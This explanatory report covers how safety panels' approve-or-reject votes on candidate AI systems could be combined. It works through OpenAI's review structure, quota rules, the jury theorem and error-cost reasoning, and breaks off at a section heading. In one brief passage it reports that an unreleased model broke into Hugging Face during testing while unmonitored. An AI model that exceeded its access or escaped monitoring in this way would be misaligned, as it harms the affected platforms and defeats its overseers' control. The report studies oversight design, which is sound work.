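# Combining pass-or-fail votes of safety panels on candidate AI systems

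## What a safety panel is asked, and what an approval means

A safety panel is a group of reviewers, human or AI, that examines an AI system before its developer releases it or puts it to wider use. The panel is often asked only whether the system is acceptable to deploy, yes or no. The members rarely all agree, so turning their answers into one decision requires a rule. If three of five members say yes, for example, the system goes ahead under majority rule but stops under a rule of unanimity. Economists, political scientists and philosophers study such rules in voting theory, also called social choice theory. Statisticians study how often the combined answer will be right when each member is sometimes wrong. Both lines of work start from each member's yes or no, which is harder to interpret than it looks.

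In this report, a *candidate* is the model version, configuration, or deployment policy being judged. A *reviewer* is a voting member of the panel. A *vote* is a reviewer's answer on one candidate, "approve" or "reject", with no indication of degree. A *score* is a reviewer's rating of a candidate on a numerical scale, such as 0 to 10. A *ranking* orders the candidates from best to worst but doesn't show how far apart they are or whether any of them is acceptable. A reviewer's *bar* is the lowest score at which they approve a candidate. The *quota* is the number or share of approvals a candidate needs to pass the panel.

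### Who reviews, and what they deliver

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, gives the central role in the company's internal review to a Safety Advisory Group (SAG) of leaders from different parts of the company. The framework covers only events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three areas in which AI could cause such harms: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. In each area, it defines a High level of capability, which requires sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical level, which requires them during development too.

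The SAG works from two documents, a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. The Capabilities Report contains the results of automated tests. The group uses these to judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", which may mean attacks by human experts or laboratory studies by outsiders. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur in the planned deployment, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group can then declare that it is confident in the safeguards and recommend deployment, request more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of deployment. A decision to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or to let customers fine-tune it, can bring the same model back as a new candidate.

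The SAG gives a recommendation with reasons. OpenAI Leadership, the framework's term for the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, so the SAG cannot delay a release by withholding its opinion. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

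OpenAI has published very little about how the SAG reaches its own opinion. Leadership appoints the chair and appoints the members for one-year terms. The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". The framework does not specify the group's size, a quota or a voting procedure. If five members split three to two, the framework would allow the chair to follow the majority, follow the minority or ask everyone to re-examine the evidence.

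The events of summer 2026 have not changed this, as far as the public documents show. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* set out how the company meets new legal duties in California and the European Union. It added a requirement to write down why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail, with the SAG's recommendations as one input. For deployment governance, it refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework, and the accompanying notice said that framework was still the foundation of OpenAI's approach (OpenAI, 2026). Then, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 18 August the company announced it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because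 the document no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a finished rewrite of its framework. *Path to Astra*, which announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks on 1 September, still linked to Version 2, from April 2025. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and added that a framework to codify such practices was in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and external release. Version 2 therefore appears to remain the latest complete text on who recommends and who decides. The status of the staff behind the evidence is also disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in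 *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

Other developers have broadly similar arrangements. OpenAI notes that its two reports parallel those in the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed its criteria for deciding which risks to track. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists accountability as a recurring feature, meaning that developers state an intention to set up internal and external oversight. METR also stresses that each policy is distinct. Oversight could involve a vote, a consensus procedure or one person's judgement, so the comparison does not establish whether reviewers at Anthropic, Meta or anywhere else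 vote. OpenAI publishes no voting rule. Voting theory therefore serves as a model of what these bodies could do with their members' opinions and should not be read as a description of what they do now.

### A vote as a score that reaches a bar

The simplest model of a vote has two ingredients. Write sᵢ(x) for the score that reviewer i gives to candidate x, and bᵢ for that reviewer's bar. Then:

- reviewer i approves x if sᵢ(x) ≥ bᵢ, and rejects x otherwise;
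- x passes the panel if the number of approvals is at least the quota q.

Nobody at OpenAI has to produce a number like sᵢ(x). The company describes its threshold decisions as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence. The score is therefore an idealisation, but it can fit a single reviewer's votes if she can rank the candidates from best to worst and never approves one while rejecting another that she considers better. Her approvals then form an unbroken run from the top of her ranking down to some point, so anyone can assign numbers to the candidates and place a bar at that point to reproduce all her votes. Comparing or adding scores across reviewers requires more, because one person's 7 must then mean roughly what another person's 7 means.

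The model also assumes that a reviewer's bar stays fixed as she works through the candidates. But a reviewer who sees two alarming candidates in the morning may approve a mediocre one in the afternoon because it looks good by contrast. Her bar has then dropped, so her morning and afternoon approvals mean different things. The model also assumes that reviewers vote honestly, which they may not do if they stand to gain from a particular outcome.

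### Why a rejection is ambiguous

Two reviewers can cast identical votes to reject a new coding assistant for different reasons. The first gives it a 4, below her bar of 6, because she thinks users can easily talk it out of its refusals. The second gives it a 7, as most of his colleagues would, but his bar is 8.

The first reviewer disagrees with her colleagues about a fact. From the evidence, she judges the system more dangerous than they do, and either she or they are wrong. The second agrees with his colleagues about how dangerous the system is but tolerates less danger. The distinction matters mainly because the two disagreements have different remedies. A better test of the refusals could move the first reviewer from 4 to 7 and change her vote, or could move everyone else down to 4. The same test would not change the second reviewer's vote, since it would only confirm what he already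 believed. To change his vote, the developer has to make the candidate safer, or somebody with the authority to do so has to settle what standard the panel should apply.

Collecting more votes does not resolve the ambiguity. A vote depends only on whether sᵢ(x) − bᵢ is negative, so adding 2 to all of a reviewer's scores and to her bar changes none of her votes. A pessimist with a relaxed standard and an optimist with a strict one can therefore produce identical voting records over any number of candidates. Telling them apart requires something beyond the votes. The panel could ask for the score along with the vote, or prescribe a common bar. It could also include a reference candidate whose quality nobody disputes, so that each reviewer's vote on it gives some information about her bar.

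OpenAI's framework only partly divides the two questions between different people. The SAG assesses a model's capabilities and the risk that remains after safeguards, which are matters of fact. Leadership decides whether to accept that risk, which is a matter of tolerance. But the SAG also has to say whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To answer that, a member has to estimate the remaining risk and decide how much is too much, and the framework sets no numerical threshold.

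The Astra case shows the factual side moving while the standard stood still. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), on 18 August, the company had preliminary evidence that the model might meet the Critical threshold. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, it concluded that the model did meet it. The threshold had not changed in between. (The commitment that went with the threshold was severe: as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted, the framework bound OpenAI to pause development once a model reached it.)

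The Hugging Face breach involved an error of fact, but it led to a stricter rule. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom Constantin cites, the company was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what that model could do. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at or above a certain level of capability, regardless of anyone's estimate of the particular model, even though this takes roughly 20% more computing. People who distrust their own estimates can reasonably raise their standards as insurance. A reviewer who does this might struggle to say whether she rejected a system because she scored it low or because she set a high bar.

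Reviewers who hold the same beliefs and the same bar can also vote differently because they handle uncertainty differently. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a capability threshold, without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule this out. A reviewer who adopts that policy scores a candidate near the bad end of what the evidence allows, while a colleague may score it at the middle. A pass-or-fail ballot also lacks the SAG's option of asking for more evaluation. A reviewer who wants another month of testing has to reject or abstain, so some rejections mean "unsafe" and others mean "not yet". If the overall verdict depends on several separate requirements, a rejection also doesn't show which of them the candidate failed.

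### Acceptable, better than today's system, or the best available

A reviewer with settled views on the facts and on how much risk to tolerate still needs to know which standard "Is this acceptable?" refers to. The standard could be a fixed level of safety, or it could be the score of the system people use now, perhaps with some slack.

A candidate can pass under either reading and fail under the other. Suppose the fixed bar is 6. If the system in use scores 4 and the candidate scores 5, the candidate fails the fixed standard but passes the comparison. Rejecting it leaves the public with the worse system, unless the developer withdraws that one too. If the system in use scores 8 and the candidate scores 7, the candidate passes the fixed standard but fails the comparison. Comparison with slack also lets scores drift down over time. If each new version may score up to half a point less than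 the one before it, five releases in a row can pass, taking the score from 8 to 5.5, which is below the fixed bar.

OpenAI uses both kinds of standard. Some of its thresholds compare a model with a fixed baseline, so successive models do not shift the standard. For example, a model reaches the High level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could. Other parts of the framework let the baseline move. When the SAG judges safeguards, it considers the risk that other developers' deployments already create. If a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its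 safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Such a clause is sensible because a safeguard prevents less harm when the same capability is freely available elsewhere. But it has an odd effect on votes. A reviewer could reject a candidate in March and approve it in June only because of what another company did in April, with no new evidence about the candidate and no change in how much she values safety. The Frontier Governance Framework also uses a comparison, but more narrowly. If a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice, OpenAI does not consider it necessary to update its published safety report. This exempts the company from some paperwork but does not by itself approve a deployment.

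If half of a panel applies the fixed standard and the other half compares the candidate with the current system, the total number of approvals doesn't measure support on either question. The panel can easily avoid this by printing the intended meaning of approval on the ballot.

"Acceptable" also differs from "best available". Several candidates may be acceptable when the developer can ship only one, so approving them all does not settle which to ship. If none is acceptable, a reviewer who approves the least bad one has compared the candidates instead of judging whether each is acceptable. The SAG can also add a candidate when it turns down a deployment, by recommending alternative conditions such as access for a smaller group of vetted users.

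### How far developers agree on acceptable risk

A panel deciding how much risk to tolerate has few suitable industry standards to borrow. In older fields, risk managers routinely set criteria in advance, including how much risk is acceptable, and later compare their findings with them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, reviewed the literature on each stage of this process as it applies to the most capable general-purpose models. They found a lack of stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to the pace of technical change, and safety practices that often fit badly with established risk management or may even undermine it. Most existing AI-specific standards predate these models and address systems with one narrow task.

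Their review lists problems without proposing solutions. They describe the list as illustrative, and it does not measure how much developers disagree. But the disagreement extends to the definition of risk. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety, defines it through the probability and severity of harm. A reviewer trained on the first might let a candidate's benefits offset some of its dangers in a single score, while one trained on the second would probably leave the benefits out. Their scores would then differ even if they agreed about every consequence of the deployment.

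OpenAI's documents differ on which harms count. The Preparedness Framework covers harms starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework, which has to satisfy legislation, includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Neither document gives the highest tolerable probability of such an event, which a reviewer would need to set a bar. They refer instead to "acceptable levels" and "appropriate safety margins". OpenAI describes its approach to some dangers, such as the large-scale manipulation of public opinion, as exploratory.

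OpenAI's leaders concede much of this in the most recent initiative. In late 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards that would require every developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, an index of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. A Greek account, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), adds that the proposal does not settle how the standards would be enforced and that Pachocki himself regards perplexity figures as hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders cannot verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published. The company also complained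 that it makes its safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

Developers seem to have converged on a sequence of steps (set thresholds, test the model, add safeguards, have somebody review the result), but they seem to agree much less on the level of risk at which the reviewer should reject the model. Until they agree on that level, each panel member will apply their own unless the panel sets one.

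### Five reviewers and three candidates

An invented example shows how votes, scores and rankings differ. Five reviewers score three candidates, A, B and C, from 0 to 10, with higher scores for safer candidates. All five use the scale in the same way and set their bar at 6, so any difference in their votes comes from disagreement about how safe a candidate is, not from different levels of tolerance.

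| Candidate | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 4 | Reviewer 5 | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

A panel that collects only votes receives the ballots in the second and third columns below, but not these scores. The last column gives the ranking each reviewer would have submitted if asked.

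| Reviewer | Approves | Rejects | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | C | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B | C | A, B, C |
| 3 | A, B | C | A, B, C |
| 4 | B, C | A | C, B, A |
| 5 | B | A, C | B, C, A |

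## Majority, supermajority or unanimity for a single candidate

In the example with five reviewers, B has five approvals and C has one, so almost any sensible rule passes B and rejects C. A has three approvals and two rejections, so it passes under simple majority but fails if the panel requires four approvals or all five. One way to argue for a rule is to list the conditions a fair procedure should meet and work out which rules meet them. The other is to ask which rule's mistakes would do the least harm.

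### The conditions behind simple majority

The classic result of the first kind is by the mathematician Kenneth May. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group choosing between two alternatives. For a safety panel, these are releasing a candidate and holding it back. Each member votes +1 for release, −1 against it, or 0 if indifferent, and the group's decision is also +1, −1 or 0, where 0 is a tie. May proved that simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions:

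- *Decisiveness*: every possible combination of votes leads to exactly one decision.
- *Anonymity*: if two members swap votes, the decision stays the same.
- *Neutrality*: if every member reverses their vote, the decision reverses too.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if the decision is a tie or a release, and one member moves towards release, the new decision is a release.

Hansen (2009) goes through the short proof in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*. By anonymity, only the numbers of approvals, rejections and abstentions matter. Suppose approvals equal rejections and the rule chose release. If everyone reversed their vote, neutrality would require the opposite decision, but the numbers would be the same, so the decision could not change. Equal numbers must therefore produce a tie. By positive responsiveness, one more approval turns the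 tie into a release, and further approvals do not change that decision. By neutrality, more rejections than approvals must likewise produce a rejection.

For each condition, Hansen also gives a rule that breaks it but meets the other three. Counting one member's vote twice breaks anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority for release breaks neutrality. A rule that requires unanimity to approve or reject, and otherwise deadlocks, breaks positive responsiveness, since a panel split three to two stays deadlocked when another member switches to approval. A rule under which a tie adopts both alternatives breaks decisiveness, and is useless to a panel because it cannot both release a model and withhold it.

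Neutrality is the hardest of the four conditions to defend for a safety panel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, requiring a supermajority for one alternative can be justified when there is a presumption in favour of the other, as with the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. A similar presumption against release seems reasonable where release is hard to undo. A developer that holds back a model's weights today can publish them next month, but it cannot recall weights it has already published. The presumption is weaker if holding the candidate back leaves people using a more dangerous system. In either case, May's theorem makes clear that someone who wants a supermajority has to argue that wrongly releasing a candidate differs in some way from wrongly holding one back.

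### Judging each candidate on its own

Without neutrality between release and rejection, many more rules become available. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, identify the ones that remain when a panel judges each candidate separately. Their voters have scores and bars, as in the first section's model, and the group may pass any number of candidates, including none. They prove that a rule is a fixed quota if and only if it meets these conditions:

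- *Independence of other candidates*: whether a candidate passes depends only on which reviewers approve it.
- *Anonymity*: it does not matter which reviewer cast which vote.
- *Equality*: if every reviewer gives two candidates the same score, both pass or both fail.
- *Approval monotonicity*: an extra approval never turns a pass into a fail.

These conditions lead to a quota. Independence makes the decision on a candidate depend only on which reviewers approve it, and anonymity makes it depend only on how many do. Monotonicity means that if three approvals are enough, so are four, so each candidate has a minimum number of approvals. Equality makes that minimum the same for all candidates. Simple majority and unanimity are both quota rules, as are the useless extremes of passing everything and passing nothing.

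Independence excludes the most, ruling out both passing only the candidate with the most approvals and using the scores for anything beyond the votes. For example, Reviewer 5 could not change A's prospects by lowering her score from 2 to 0, because she rejects A either way. Anonymity rules out giving a specialist extra weight or a named member a veto. Equality rules out a stricter quota for particular candidates, so a panel that wants five approvals for open-weight models and four for hosted ones has to run two separate procedures. Monotonicity rules out sending a candidate back because its unanimous approval seemed suspicious.

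Lackner and Maly (2022), in *Approval-Based Shortlisting*, had already reached a similar result for juries that shortlist candidates. Their voters submit approvals without scores. They assume anonymity, equal treatment of candidates, the same verdict for candidates with equal numbers of approvals, and efficiency, meaning that a candidate cannot pass while one with more approvals fails. Only quota rules satisfy all four conditions and independence. They call the equal treatment of candidates "neutrality", but May's condition of that name concerns the two verdicts on one candidate. The quota may depend on the size of the panel in any way. One of their examples is the Baseball Hall of Fame, which uses a threshold of 75% of the voters.

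A rule without independence might pass only the candidates with the most approvals. Suppose A has three approvals and B has five, so A fails. If three reviewers withdrew their approval of B, B would have two and A would pass, although nobody had changed their mind about A. This would be a strange way to decide whether A is safe. It would also be impractical when candidates arrive months apart, since the verdict on the first would have to wait for the others.

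But there are also reasons to reject independence. Lackner and Maly note that a small difference in approvals may not reflect a real difference in quality, so one might prefer to put the cutoff at a large gap in approvals. With a fixed quota of three out of five, a candidate with three approvals passes and a candidate with two fails, even if the difference comes from one reviewer's mistake. Dong and colleagues give three grounds for withholding consent and accept quotas only for insufficient support. The other two, a minority's strong shared objection and the availability of a clearly better candidate, require information that the number of approvals does not contain.

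None of these conditions determines a particular quota. Dong and colleagues let the quota depend on the application, and suggest that some settings may need 90% support while in others 40% is enough.

### Abstentions, ties and the default

Reviewers may abstain because they have a conflict of interest, missed the briefing or want more testing. In the models used by Dong and colleagues and by Lackner and Maly, a reviewer either approves a candidate or does not, so an abstention has the same effect as a rejection. In May's model, an abstention counts as 0, and the result depends on comparing approvals with rejections.

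Whether a majority is measured against the votes cast or the whole panel can change the verdict. Suppose three of seven reviewers approve a candidate, two reject it and two abstain. The candidate passes three to two under a majority of the votes cast, but fails under a majority of the whole panel, which requires four approvals. A rule of "more than half" is therefore ambiguous unless the panel specifies which total it uses. Counting only the votes cast also allows a single approval to pass a candidate when the other six members abstain, so a panel that does this should set a minimum number of votes.

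The panel also needs to decide what happens when a vote falls short of the quota. The natural default is that a new candidate stays unreleased. When a system is already in use, the vote is often on whether to withdraw it, so the default is that it stays in use. Suppose a panel of seven requires five votes for any change, and three reviewers consider a system acceptable while four do not. The system stays unreleased if it is new, because only three reviewers would approve it, but it stays in use if it is already deployed, because only four would withdraw it. The panel can remove this difference by letting each permission expire after, say, a year and requiring a vote to renew it.

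A quota also constrains releases only if the panel's verdict is binding. OpenAI's leadership can decide without its advisory group, so even a strict quota within that group would not let its members block a release.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The second approach to choosing a rule starts from reviewers' mistakes. In 1785, the French philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to any question whose correct answer does not depend on the vote, and one of its examples is an expert panel judging whether a technology is safe.

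Condorcet assumed competence, meaning that each member is right with the same probability p, above one half, whether the technology is safe or unsafe. He also assumed independence, meaning that once we know whether the technology is safe, learning that one member was wrong does not change the probability that another was. His theorem states that, under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

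If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, a majority of five 94.2% and a majority of seven 96.7%. If each is right only 60% of the time, a majority of seven is right 71% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of seven is right only 29% of the time, and larger panels would do even worse.

The theorem applies to disagreements about facts. Majority voting cannot resolve differences in the safety standards reviewers apply, so the panel has to agree on a standard first, and "safe" can then mean that the candidate truly meets it. The theorem's assumption that reviewers err independently is also demanding, since reviewers who read the same flawed test report will tend to be wrong together.

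If safe and unsafe candidates are equally common, simple majority gives the highest probability of a correct decision under Condorcet's assumptions. This measure treats a wrong approval and a wrong rejection as equally bad, so a panel that considers one of them much worse needs a different quota.

### Setting the quota by the cost of errors

To find that quota, let p be the probability that a reviewer approves a safe candidate and q the probability that she approves an unsafe one. (In the first section, q stood for the quota. Here it does not.) Suppose a reviewers approve and r reject. If the candidate is safe and the reviewers' errors are independent, the probability of that exact set of votes is pᵃ(1 − p)ʳ. If it is unsafe, the probability is qᵃ(1 − q)ʳ. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

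odds that the candidate is safe = prior odds × (p/q)ᵃ × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))ʳ.

The prior odds are the odds before anyone votes. Each approval multiplies them by p/q, which is above 1 if reviewers approve safe candidates more often than unsafe ones. Each rejection multiplies them by (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is then below 1.

Let W be the loss from a wrong approval and R the loss from a wrong rejection. If the panel passes the candidate, the expected loss is W times the probability that the candidate is unsafe. If the panel stops it, the expected loss is R times the probability that it is safe. Passing has the lower expected loss when the odds that the candidate is safe are higher than W/R. For example, if a wrong approval is 20 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the panel should pass the candidate only if the odds that it is safe are better than 20 to 1.

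In this example, seven reviewers have p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, and safe and unsafe candidates are equally common, so the prior odds that a candidate is safe are 1. Each approval multiplies the odds by 4 and each rejection divides them by 4. With k approvals and 7 − k rejections, the odds are 4²ᵏ⁻⁷. The table covers each quota from a bare majority to unanimity. The second column gives the odds when a candidate receives exactly that many approvals, and the last gives the range of W/R for which that quota is best.

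| Quota | Odds that the candidate is safe | Safe candidates passed | Unsafe candidates passed | Best when W/R is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 to 1 | 96.7% | 3.3% | 1/4 and 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 64 to 1 | 85.2% | 0.47% | 4 and 64 |
| 6 of 7 | 1,024 to 1 | 57.7% | 0.037% | 64 and 1,024 |
| 7 of 7 | 16,384 to 1 | 21.0% | 0.0013% | 1,024 and 16,384 |

Unanimity stops nearly all unsafe candidates, but it also stops almost four in five safe ones. Given 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe candidates, a panel with a quota of five wrongly approves about 4.7 and wrongly rejects 148, while a panel that requires unanimity wrongly approves about 0.01 and wrongly rejects 790. Moving from five to unanimity therefore adds about 138 wrong rejections for each wrong approval it prevents. That is worthwhile only if a wrong approval is more than 138 times as bad as a wrong rejection, and a quota of six is still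 better than unanimity until that ratio reaches 1,024.

Ratios that high are possible for the catastrophic harms that OpenAI tracks, but W has to include the probability that an unsafe candidate will cause the harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that the harm would cost $200 billion and delaying a safe candidate would cost $100 million. If every unsafe release led to the harm, the ratio would be 2,000 and the panel should require unanimity. If one in a hundred did, the expected cost would be $2 billion, the ratio would be 20, and five approvals would be enough. Reviewers who agree about everything else could easily disagree about that probability, and so about the quota.

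Above a ratio of 16,384, no result from this panel justifies release. Even seven approvals leave a risk of about 1 in 16,385 that the candidate is unsafe, which is too high at such stakes. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, derive the general condition: if the costs and the prior together outweigh all the votes combined, the decision-maker should ignore the panel. The developer can then obtain stronger evidence or reduce the harm a release could do, for instance by limiting access. Nine approvals from reviewers of the same quality would raise the odds of safety to 262,144 to 1. Seven approvals from reviewers who were right 90% of the time would raise them, in theory, to almost 4.8 million to 1. The odds grow this fast because the formula treats every vote as independent evidence.

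The prior matters as well. Developers usually test their models before a panel sees them, so most candidates that reach the panel may be safe. If 19 out of 20 are safe, all the odds in the table are 19 times as high, and a cost ratio of 20 requires four approvals instead of five. A panel that relies on the developer's screening should check that it works. If half of the candidates were actually unsafe, four approvals would give odds of only 4 to 1.

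The formula also suggests how to treat abstentions. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, only the lead of approvals over rejections matters, since an approval and a rejection cancel out. At a cost ratio of 20, the panel needs a lead of three. Five approvals and two rejections give that lead, and so do three approvals and four abstentions if the abstentions carry no information. A quota of five approvals would stop the candidate with three, even though the evidence for it is equally strong. But if reviewers tend to abstain when a candidate worries them, an abstention should lower the odds, though probably by less than a rejection.

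Approvals and rejections no longer cancel out if reviewers are better at recognising safe candidates than unsafe ones. Suppose they approve 95% of safe candidates and 40% of unsafe ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that a candidate is safe by only 2.4, while a rejection divides them by 12. Five approvals and two rejections give odds of about 0.52 to 1, so the candidate is more likely to be unsafe than safe. The same vote gave 64 to 1 before, although these reviewers are only slightly less accurate than the earlier ones, at 77.5% on an even mix of candidates. A panel that wants to set its quota by this method therefore needs to know both error rates, not just overall accuracy.

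### Reviewers of unequal skill

If some reviewers are better than others, the same reasoning leads to weighted votes. Nitzan and Paroush proved the general result for reviewers who make independent errors, never abstain and are equally good at judging safe and unsafe candidates. Let xᵢ be +1 if reviewer i approves and −1 if she rejects, and let pᵢ be the probability that she is right. The optimal rule is to pass the candidate when

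Σ xᵢ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) + ln(prior odds) + ln(R/W) > 0.

Taking the natural logarithm of the earlier condition gives each reviewer a weight equal to the logarithm of her odds of being right. The weight is 2.20 for a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, 1.39 at 80%, 0.85 at 70%, 0.41 at 60% and zero at 50%. A reviewer who is wrong more often than right has a negative weight, so her approval counts against the candidate.

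Nitzan and Paroush credit Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman, as well as their own earlier work, with the part of this result that covers equal costs and an even prior. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan later derived the optimal rule in a framework that generalises several of the earlier results (*The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, 1997).

Weighting can reverse a majority. In the example, Reviewers 1, 2 and 3 approve A, while 4 and 5 reject it. Suppose the first three are right 70% of the time and the other two 90%. The approvals then have a total weight of 2.54 and the rejections 4.39. With an even prior, the odds are more than 6 to 1 that A is unsafe.

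Nitzan and Paroush show that, if both kinds of error are equally bad and the prior is even, the best rule is to follow one member whenever that member's weight exceeds the sum of all the others'. For example, a reviewer who is right 80% of the time outweighs two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time. If all three have equal votes, the majority is right only 74.4% of the time, which is worse than the best reviewer alone.

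It is hard to find out how accurate each reviewer is. The safest method is to have reviewers judge test candidates whose status is already known, such as models with a deliberately planted dangerous flaw, but this takes a lot of tests. If a reviewer is right about 16 out of 20 candidates, an exact 95% confidence interval for her accuracy runs from about 56% to 94%. Her proper weight could then be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.8. At the low end her vote would count for almost nothing, and at the high end she could outvote two reviewers who are each 79% accurate.

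Reviewers' skill can also be estimated when nobody knows which past candidates were safe. *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (Allouche, Lang and Yger, 2021) traces the method to work by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene in 1979. For a safety panel, an analyst would first assume that the majority was right about each past candidate, and estimate from that how often each reviewer approves safe candidates and unsafe ones. The analyst would then put those rates into the odds formula to calculate a new probability that each candidate was safe, use the new probabilities to estimate the rates again, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. Reviewers who often agree with the emerging consensus end up with large weights, and those who seem to vote at random end up with small ones.

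Estimating reviewers' reliability from their agreement requires many votes by the same people. Seven reviewers have fourteen approval rates, one each for safe candidates and one each for unsafe ones, so a panel that has judged ten candidates could estimate them only very roughly. A more serious problem is that agreement is the method's only evidence of which candidates are safe. If five of the seven reviewers overlook the same kind of danger, the calculation will probably rate the two who notice it as unreliable and give their votes less weight.

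Seniority and confidence may be poor substitutes for measured skill. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* compared choosing the most common diagnosis with rules based on seniority or stated confidence. The most common diagnosis did at least as well in every condition tested. Confidence was not well aligned with accuracy, and the researchers suspected that different people meant different things by the same confidence rating. Unless a panel has good data on its members' past accuracy, equal votes are probably better.

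### A test on mammograms

Medical imaging offers some of the best evidence on quotas, because many experts can judge the same case and later information shows who was right. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists, who had each decided independently whether to recall the woman for further examination. The average radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without it.

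Wolf and colleagues simulated panels by drawing random groups of up to 15 radiologists and calculating what each group would have decided under three rules: simple majority, a quota, and a quota with votes weighted by skill. For the two quota rules, they used a random half of the mammograms to set the quota and the weights, and the other half to test them. They repeated this 2,500 times for each rule and group size.

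Under all three rules, groups found more cancers and caused fewer false alarms than the average radiologist. On average, they also did better than the best radiologist in the group. The weighted quota was slightly more accurate overall than the unweighted one, and simple majority was the least accurate. Adding radiologists beyond about nine made little difference.

Changing the quota let the researchers choose which error to reduce. With one quota, groups of five could find 86.1% of the cancers with about as many false alarms as a single radiologist. With another, they could lower the false alarm rate to 22.6% while finding about as many cancers as a single radiologist. A recall corresponds to a rejection by a safety panel, so lowering the quota for recall is like raising the quota for approval. The researchers also suggest a cheaper procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram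 and a larger group votes only if they disagree.

*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports a smaller benefit from majority voting in simulated groups of three to nine people reading spine images. At every group size, majorities did better than the average individual on a combined measure of both kinds of error. But for groups of three and five, the improvement in detecting actual abnormalities was not statistically significant. In a safety panel of three or five, majority rule might similarly reduce wrong rejections without clearly reducing wrong approvals.

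The mammogram results also fall well short of the jury theorem's prediction. If the radiologists' errors had been independent, a simple majority of five would have found 90.9% of the cancers with a false alarm rate of 21.4%. The actual groups of five found 86.1% of the cancers only at a single radiologist's false alarm rate, and lowered the false alarm rate to 22.6% only at a single radiologist's detection rate. The radiologists had not discussed the cases or seen each other's answers. Some mammograms were probably hard for almost everyone, so when one radiologist missed a cancer, the others were more likely to miss it too.

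## When reviewers share evidence and make the same mistakes

The odds in the previous section depend on every vote being independent evidence, but reviewers usually have too much in common for that. All members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group read the same two reports, for example. Reviewers who trained in the same field tend to overlook the same problems, and AI reviewers from rival companies learned from much of the same text. Members who talk before voting, or hear each other's votes, can also pass on their mistakes.

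### How many independent votes a panel is worth

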